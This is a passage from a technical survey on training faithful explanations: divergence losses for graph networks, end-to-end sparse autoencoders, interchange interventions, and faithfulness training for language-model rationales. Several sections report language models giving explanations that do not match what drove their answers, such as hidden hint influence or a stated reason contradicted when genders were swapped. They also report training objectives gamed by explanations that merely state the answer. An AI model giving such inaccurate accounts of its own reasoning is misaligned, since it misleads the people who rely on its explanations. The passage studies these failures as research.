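Their repair compares the network's internal vectors, called embeddings, as well as its outputs. The assumption is that if a layer gives two graphs similar embeddings, later layers will process them similarly. The simpler version penalises the squared distance between the embeddings of the full graph and the subgraph at each layer. The other version allows for the fact that some directions in the embedding space matter more than others:

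1. It collects the embeddings of many graphs and groups them into about 20 clusters.
2. It describes each embedding by its distances to the cluster centres.
3. It penalises the squared differences between the distances for the full graph and those for the subgraph.

The penalty is added to the ordinary loss for matching the prediction. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao et al. (2023) still argue that a faithful subgraph should produce the same internal inference in the network as the full graph.

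Matching embeddings made explanations much more stable. On an artificial dataset, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times and counted the differences between runs in the six most important links. GNNExplainer's average fell from 4.39 to 2.21, and that of PGExplainer, which trains a network to produce the explanations, fell from 1.38 to 0.13. On Mutag, a set of molecules, PGExplainer's AUROC for finding the right bonds rose from 83.7 to 94.5 per cent. The right bonds are those in two chemical groups that experts consider relevant, so the score partly measures plausibility.

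They also built a test in which the expected explanation depends on the model. Each graph consists of a base and an attached motif, such as a ring, and the label is the type of motif. They trained one network on data where bases and motifs were unrelated, and another on data where particular motifs tended to come with particular bases. The second network was 99.4 per cent accurate on data with this bias and 76.5 per cent accurate on data without it, so it had learned to rely partly on the base. A faithful explanation of the second network should therefore put less weight on the motif than one of the first. The table gives the AUROC for ranking motif links above the others.

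| Method | Network trained on unbiased data | Network trained on biased data |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| PGExplainer with matched embeddings | 0.795 | 0.266 |

Matching only the prediction hid the bias because it gave nearly the same explanation for both networks. This is good evidence for the repair, although 0.266 may overstate the bias. That score means the explanations usually ranked motif links below the rest. With three types of motif, a network that used only the base would be right about a third of the time on unbiased data. The biased network was right three quarters of the time, so it must still have used the motif a good deal.

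### Sparse autoencoders trained on the model's output

The clearest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into readable parts. An encoder turns the activation vector at one layer into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. A decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions, one for each active feature. Ordinary training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. As with concepts extracted from image classifiers, a reconstruction with a small error can still leave out something that matters greatly to the model's output.

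Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore train on the output. They replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the remaining layers of the frozen model, and minimise

KL(ŷ‖y) + sparsity penalty,

where y is the model's ordinary distribution over the next token and ŷ is the one after the replacement. The patched distribution comes first, so as written this is reverse KL.

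They tested the method mainly on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, using autoencoders with 46,080 possible features. For the same number of active features, the replacement raised the model's cross-entropy on text by less than 45 per cent of the increase with ordinary autoencoders. The table compares three autoencoders from one layer that raise cross-entropy by similar amounts. The third is also trained to match activations at later layers.

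| Training | Active features per token | Features ever in use | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL on the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With KL alone, the explanation of each prediction is less than half as long as with the ordinary autoencoder. But Braun and colleagues found two signs that it may describe something other than the model's ordinary computation. Activations at every later layer were much further from the original than with the ordinary autoencoder, even though the two degraded the output equally. And when they trained with another random seed, they got a largely different set of features. If two different sets of features reproduce the output equally well, we can't tell from the output which one the model uses. Freezing the model doesn't rule out a different computation,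 because unusual activations can make the same weights do something they normally don't.

Their remedy adds the squared differences between the original and patched activations at all later layers to the loss. Errors at those layers fell almost to the level of the ordinary autoencoder, and the features became stable across seeds. This method needs a few more active features than KL alone. In an automated test, one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict when it was active. By this measure, the features were at least as interpretable as those from ordinary training. Either form of end-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

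Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have turned an evaluation measure into a training target. They reply that an explanation should account for as much of the model's performance as possible, so it is right to optimise for that directly. Their own results suggest this reply is incomplete, because the autoencoders trained on KL alone did very well on performance but were the ones with unstable features.

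Matching later layers also leaves some differences undetected. Suppose the next layer only adds two activations. If an autoencoder turns (1, 1) into (2, 0), the sum and everything after it stay the same, but the whole effect now appears to come from the first activation. Only a comparison at the autoencoder's own layer would show the change. Braun and colleagues leave that comparison out on purpose, so that the autoencoder can ignore parts of the activations that the model doesn't use.

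Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains with reconstruction error in the usual way and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, out of 500 million in his main comparison. KL and reconstruction error can differ in scale by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so he rescales the KL term in every batch to equal the reconstruction error. This short fine-tuning reduced the rise in cross-entropy by 20 to 50 per cent. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, it did as well as or better than training with both terms throughout, except when only 20 features could be active.

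Much of the error that KL removes seems to be simple. A rank-2 correction to the autoencoder's weights, close to the smallest possible, gave more than half of the improvement. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL alone, the output was as good as with both loss terms, but the reconstruction error was much worse. This again shows how little the output constrains the activations that produce it.

Karvonen then scored the autoencoders on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful their features are. One test, RAVEL, measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering a related one, such as the language spoken there. Fine-tuning improved RAVEL scores for autoencoders with a sparsity penalty and lowered them for those with a fixed number of active features. Autoencoders trained with KL from the start scored notably lower on RAVEL and several other tests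 than those trained on reconstruction error, although their effect on cross-entropy was similar to that of the fine-tuned ones. Karvonen suggests that training with KL from the start may have produced fundamentally different features.

He offers two other interpretations. The first is that training on KL requires the text in its original order, so neighbouring examples are correlated, which may have hurt the features. But all the autoencoders in that comparison received the data in the same order, so this explanation works only if the correlation harms KL training more than ordinary training. The second is that the tests favour features with neat human labels, while the model's real features may be more tangled. If so, the KL-trained features could be more faithful and less readable, and the SAEBench results can't rule that out.

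### Measuring the divergence under interventions

Defenders of divergence losses can reply that the fault lies in the test cases, which never varied the figures in pounds and euros separately, so KL could not distinguish them. If half the test cases changed only the pounds, as in the example, the average divergence would be 0.88 nats and the explanation would fail. The remedy is to keep the divergence and measure it under interventions, which change one thing at a time.

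Interventions can also be made inside a network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start with a causal model, a small program whose steps people can read, and assign each of its variables to a group of neurons. An interchange intervention then works like this:

1. Run the network on a source input and record the activations of one group.
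2. Run it on a base input, but overwrite that group with the recorded values.
3. Make the corresponding swap in the causal model.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention training updates the network to reduce the cross-entropy between its outputs and the causal model's. When the causal model gives a single definite answer, its entropy is zero, so the cross-entropy equals the forward KL.

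Their smallest example is a network that computes "A and B". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one hidden unit has the value 0.45A + 0.05B and the other 0.05A + 0.5B. The network answers "true" if the sum of the two units exceeds 1. It is right for all four inputs because the sum is 1.05 when both A and B are true and at most 0.55 otherwise. The causal model has one variable for A and one for B, and the claim is that each unit represents one of them.

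We can test this by taking the first unit's value from an input where only A is true, which gives 0.45, and the second unit's value from an input where only B is true, which gives 0.50. With A and B both true, the causal model outputs "true", but the network's sum is 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps, although its ordinary outputs are all correct. After one training update, it passes all 32.

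In a larger task, the network's input is an image of four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test images contain combinations that Geiger and colleagues removed from the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Correct answers: training data | Correct answers: test data | Correct under swaps: test data |
|---|---|---|---|
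| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Extra examples made by swapping digits | 99.4 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange interventions | 99.6 | 93.9 | 94.9 |

The ordinary network agreed with the causal model on 99.1 per cent of the training data but on none of the test data, so it had clearly learned something other than the causal model.

In an experiment on judging whether one sentence follows from another, extra training examples made a network's answers perfect, but it still did very poorly under swaps. Interchange training brought both scores close to 100 per cent. The low score shows only that the network didn't keep the chosen variable in the neurons that Geiger and colleagues had assigned to it. The network might have kept the same variable somewhere else.

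Interchange training changes the network, which is a drawback, as with all retraining, for an auditor who wants to understand an existing model. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues freeze the original model and train a second network, the proxy, to imitate it. The proxy has to match the original's predictions both on ordinary texts and on texts in which one concept has changed.

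Suppose a restaurant review praises the food and complains about the service. Someone rewrites it so that the service is good, and the original model predicts a rating for the new version. The proxy processes the old version, but with its internal "service" activations replaced by those from another review with good service. Training moves the proxy's prediction towards the original model's rating of the rewritten review. Only the replaced activations carry information about the change in service, so the proxy has to store what matters about service in them. The original model is frozen, so the cross-entropy in this loss again differs from forward KL only by a constant.

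Wu and colleagues report that their proxy achieved the best results at the time on CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, and predicted about as accurately as the original model. A good proxy shows how the original responds when a review's description of the service changes, a causal fact that a plain alignment loss can't establish. But the interventions on activations happen only inside the proxy, so they don't show where or how the original represents service. Wu and colleagues propose deploying the proxy instead of the original, in which case the interventions would apply to the model in use.

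*CAuSE* (2025) is a method for explaining classifiers of combined data such as images and text. Its interchange loss is the KL divergence between the output distributions of two networks under the same intervention.

### What interventions require

A plain alignment loss needs only a model, some inputs and a way to predict from the explanation. Intervention losses also need a hypothesis about which variables the explanation contains and, for interventions on activations, which neurons correspond to them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies interchange training to models for patients with type 1 diabetes, notes that different mappings can give different results. In the digit task, Geiger and colleagues had to assign each variable to neurons directly above its part of the image, and layers near the output didn't work.

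The data are also harder to get. Changing one column in a bank's records is easy, but changing only the service in a restaurant review requires someone to rewrite it. For CEBaB, people rewrote 2,299 reviews to produce a total of 15,089 texts. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the rewrite with an existing review that agrees with the original on the other labelled concepts. The two reviews can still differ in length, style and anything else without a label, so those differences may be what changes the prediction.

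Geiger and colleagues prove that if the interchange loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is a correct abstract description of the network under the chosen mapping. In practice, the loss rarely reaches zero, and researchers test only a sample of pairs because 10,000 inputs form 100 million ordered pairs.

Swaps can also put a network into states that no real input produces. In the "A and B" example, the values 0.45 and 0.50 never occur together, so one could argue that the failure is irrelevant to how the network behaves in use. The same objection applies to classifiers run on masked photographs. But the failed swap does show that each unit depends slightly on the other input, so "this unit represents A" is only approximately right, and no test on the four ordinary inputs could have shown that.

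## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in a sentence or a paragraph. To apply an alignment loss to this explanation, let p be the model's answer probabilities for a question, and let q be a reader's answer probabilities when it is given both the question and the explanation. The reader can be the same language model or another one. The loss is KL(p‖q), as before.

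Choosing words is a discrete step, like choosing features, so training can use reinforcement learning, as INVASE does. The language model samples several explanations, and training makes those with a low KL divergence more likely.

The designer also has to decide whether to give the reader the question. A capable reader that has the question may work out the answer by itself, and q will then be close to p even when the explanation is useless. If the question is withheld, the explanation has to contain everything that matters from it.

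### The stated answer

In both cases, an explanation can minimise the loss by simply stating the model's prediction. Suppose the model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive and 0.1 of being negative. An explanation that discusses the acting and the plot might lead the reader to predict 0.8 and 0.2, for a KL of 0.037 nats. The text "positive, with 90 per cent probability" brings the KL to zero, so training favours it, and a penalty on length would favour it even more. This is the simplest form of leakage, because the text gives the answer openly instead of hiding it in a code.

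Deleting the label from the explanation helps only partly, because other wording, such as "a delight from start to finish", can also reveal the answer, and training would favour any such wording that a filter missed. A filter strict enough to remove every hint would also remove good explanations, because a good reason for calling a review positive usually makes it obvious that the review is positive.

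When the reader shares the model's network, the text of the explanation need not contain the answer. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trains language models to write rationales that agree with a program that checks them. In a coding task, the information the checker needs could be decoded almost perfectly from the network's hidden states over the rationale, but the text did not become faithful. The paper attributes this to the objective, which shapes those hidden states without constraining the words, and concludes that the training signal has to reach the generated text.

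### Divergences between answers with and without the reasoning

Recent work that trains explanations on a KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence between answer distributions, with and without a stated rationale, seems to be scarce. The closest match is *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which uses KL to measure faithfulness and not as a loss. It studies chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and blocks the answer's attention to one part of the text at a time:

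| Measure | Blocked part | Divergence | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Prompt | KL(p(answer given prompt and reasoning)‖p(answer given reasoning)) | Lower |
| Necessity | Reasoning | KL(p(answer given prompt and reasoning)‖p(answer given prompt)) | Higher |

The direct effect is the text version of comparing p with a prediction made from the explanation alone. Some information from the prompt may still affect the prediction, because the reasoning tokens have already attended to the prompt and their hidden states can contain information that the words don't. Giving only the words to a separate reader would avoid this.

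The necessity measure failed a direct test. The researchers took science questions on which a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer, and had four language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. They judged that it did in 89.4 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, yet the necessity measure ranked DeepSeek's model higher. This may be because a model that openly follows a hint can still read it in the prompt when its reasoning is hidden, so hiding the reasoning changes little.

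KL worked better as a way to compare how far the answer distribution moved when the researchers changed the hint's value in the prompt and, separately, in the reasoning. During ordinary reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with hints, the prompt increasingly affected the answer more than the reasoning did. Three of their four alternative training methods kept the two effects roughly balanced or made the reasoning's effect larger. None of these methods adds a KL term. One, for example, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the parameter updates.

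*In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) trains on forward KL between two distributions over reasoning texts. One is what the model would write if given the correct answer, and the other is what it writes without that answer. The training aims to improve answer accuracy, and the loss never compares an explanation with the model's own prediction.

Another KL term is common in reinforcement learning for language models and has a different purpose again:

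objective = average reward − β · KL(π_new‖π_old).

Here π_old and π_new are the distributions over texts that the model produces before and after training. The penalty keeps π_new close to π_old so that training for reward doesn't degrade the model's writing. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, however bad the explanations are. A paper can therefore use a "KL penalty" to train explanations without measuring whether they match a prediction.

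### Preference learning on consistency

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation can't support a prediction and its opposite equally well. The task is to decide whether a hotel or product review is truthful or deceptive. When GPT-4 was asked to justify each verdict on the same review, it cited the review's positive language both times.

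Their consistency score for an explanation e of an answer a is

C(e) = ln [ M(a|x, e) / M(not a|x, e) ] − ln [ M(a|x) / M(not a|x) ],

where M is the model's probability and x the question. It measures how far the explanation moves the odds towards the answer. Suppose the model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.90 before it reads the explanation:

| Probability after reading | Consistency | KL(p‖q) |
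|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.81 | 0.037 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 2.40 | 0.144 |

KL divergence is lowest when the explanation leaves the probability at 0.90, while the consistency score keeps rising as the probability approaches 1. The consistency score therefore rewards explanations that raise the probability, which an explanation can do by simply stating the answer.

Training works like this:

1. The model writes 80 explanations of its answer for each review.
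2. The consistency score ranks them.
3. Pairs are drawn from the two ends of the ranking, the top and bottom 10 per cent for hotels and 5 per cent for products.
4. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the better text in each pair relative to the worse one. Its parameter β, set to 0.1, limits drift from the starting model, which is the job of the KL penalty above.

Before this training, between 62 and 86 per cent of explanations scored below zero, depending on the model. These are the average scores before and after:

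| Model | Hotel reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −5.6 → −0.5 | −6.5 → −3.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | −3.9 → 2.7 | −4.4 → −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 1.3 → 5.1 | −1.7 → 0.1 |

Zhao and Daumé report improvements of 43.1 to 292.3 per cent, calculated by dividing each change by the size of the starting score. The largest is Yi's rise from 1.3 to 5.1, although Llama-2's score on hotels rose more in absolute terms. In three of the six cases, the average explanation still counts against the model's own answer after training.

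To test faithfulness, they trained a student model on 10 or 20 of the original model's answers with their explanations, then had it predict the original model's answers to new reviews without explanations. Because the student doesn't see the new explanations, it can't copy an answer stated in them. Students trained on the consistency-optimised explanations scored between 1.5 and 9.7 F1 points higher than students trained on the earlier explanations. This is encouraging, but the original models had F1 scores of 93 to 94 per cent on the validation data. An explanation that teaches the student to spot fake reviews will therefore also help it match the model, whether or not it describes how the model decides.

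The paper's main example also suggests that explanations that state the answer are not screened out. The earlier explanation starts with its reasons and scores −2.7, while the optimised one opens with "The review is truthful for the following reasons" and scores 2.0. One example can't show how much of the gain comes from such openings, but rescoring the explanations without them would measure it.

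### Rewarding the mention of what changed the answer

A reward can depend on whether an explanation mentions what changed the model's answer, rather than on the stated answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan did it to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might say it was to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should then mention the secrecy.

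The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion when it changed the answer, or leaves it out when it didn't, and 0 otherwise. The insertion changed the answer in half the training cases, so a model that always or never mentions it gets only 0.5 on average. Repeating the answer does not increase the reward.

Cheah and colleagues measure the correlation between whether an input influences the model's prediction and whether the explanation mentions it. With random inserted words, the correlation reached 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. If an explanation mentions the word half the time, a correlation of 0.536 means that influence and mention agree in about 77 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For hints such as a teacher's opinion, the paper reports correlations of 0.664 and 0.607. It reports the same two figures for a different test on differently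 trained models, so one pair may be a mistake.

For that other test, supervised fine-tuning taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between Llama's answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.537 on random words. But the same models still failed to mention the insertion when they explained their answers.

Training on one kind of insertion transferred poorly to the other. The best result was Llama's 0.178 on hints after training on random words, and Qwen showed no such transfer. The influence labels come from the model before training, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the trained model's answers drifting towards those labels. The reward checks only one factor, so an explanation can mention "secretly" when it should, invent everything else and still receive the full reward.

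### Fine-tuning on constructed explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, construct explanations before training the model to produce them. They replace each word of an input in turn with a redaction marker to find the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's answer. They use this word to build three kinds of explanation: the word itself, the input with the word redacted, and a counterfactual in which the word is replaced by another intended to reverse the answer. They fine-tune Tulu-2 models on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to limit forgetting.

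An explanation passes their test if editing the input as it indicates changes the model's answer. Scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. On tweets labelled positive or negative, the 13-billion-parameter model's scores rose as follows:

| Style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| Redacting it | 0.110 | 0.204 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 | 0.595 |

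The pass rate of 0.255 is best judged against the 0.304 scored by the constructed explanations, which is roughly the most that naming one word could achieve. With two classes, if removing some single word reverses the answer, removing the most influential word does too. In the other tweets, removing a single word never reversed the answer.

Explanations that name words generalised best. Training models on tweets to give this style of explanation raised the pass rate by 0.072 on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 0.044 on classifying news. The other two styles did poorly on new tasks. Models trained to name one word also did better when allowed to name several, and they improved at redacting and rewriting tweets, which they had not been trained to do.

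In the 13-billion-parameter model trained to name words, classification accuracy on news fell from 81.5 to 59.7 per cent, although the same appendix that gives these figures states that accuracy held up. If the model's predictions had become less confident, deleting a word would reverse them more easily, which could explain some of the improvement on news. Accuracy on tweets rose, so the objection doesn't apply there.

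### Predicting answers to related questions

The observer test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. This test also gives no credit to an explanation that only repeats the model's original answer, because the observer sees that answer with or without the explanation. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs come from tables of data about real people, such as heart patients or employees, and the two people in a pair differ in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers.

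The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent counts as a gain of 33 per cent, because it removes a third of the errors. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, so explanations contain useful information about behaviour. They can also mislead, and in 5 to 15 per cent of cases all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between two groups of pedestrians and explained that it let the car continue because it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

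Much of the gain doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Gemma 3. They take this difference, which is consistent across all five families, as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But about nine tenths of the gain remains when the model writing the explanation has no information about the original model beyond its answer. Different models may share reasons, and any sensible account of heart disease may also help a reader predict what a sensible model will say.

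The same set-up suggests a better loss. Instead of comparing p and q on the question the explanation was written for, average the divergence over related questions x′:

loss = E[ KL(p(Y|x′)‖q(Y|x′, x, a, e)) ],

where the reader sees the original question x, the answer a and the explanation e. Suppose a bank's model approves an applicant with probability 0.9. Half the related applicants have a lower income, and the model approves them with probability 0.1. The rest differ only in address, and their probability stays at 0.9. From "approved" alone, a reader with no idea which change matters can do no better than even odds, for an average KL of 0.368 nats. If the reader assumes that everyone gets the same answer, the average is 0.88. An explanation that says income was decisive and address irrelevant can bring it to zero. This is the idea behind measuring divergence under interventions, with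 the changes made to the question.

Using KL here would also avoid the limit that randomness in the model's answers places on accuracy. If a model answers yes 60 per cent of the time, no reader can predict its answer correctly more than 60 per cent of the time, but a reader that gives yes a probability of 0.6 has a KL of zero. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimate that such randomness limits the gain to 77.8 per cent even for a perfect predictor. However, p(Y|x′) may have to be estimated from many sampled answers.

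The closest method in practice to this loss scores the reader's prediction as right or wrong. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and have a language model write out its reasoning. A second model reads that reasoning and predicts how the first would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the prediction is right. Training then makes reasoning that led to right predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

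On one dataset, the reader at first detected 12 per cent of the answers that the hint had changed, and later 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Hints against an answer were much harder for the reader. A combined score for detection and false alarms rose only from 53 to 57 per cent for these hints, but from 34 to 72 per cent for hints in favour of an answer.

With more varied related questions written by a language model, the reader's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. The hint experiments are easier because the related question is always the original without the hint and there are only two possible answers, so the reasoning needs to convey only whether the hint made the difference. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings and saw no transfer between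 them, so a divergence averaged over one kind of related question may improve explanations only for that kind.
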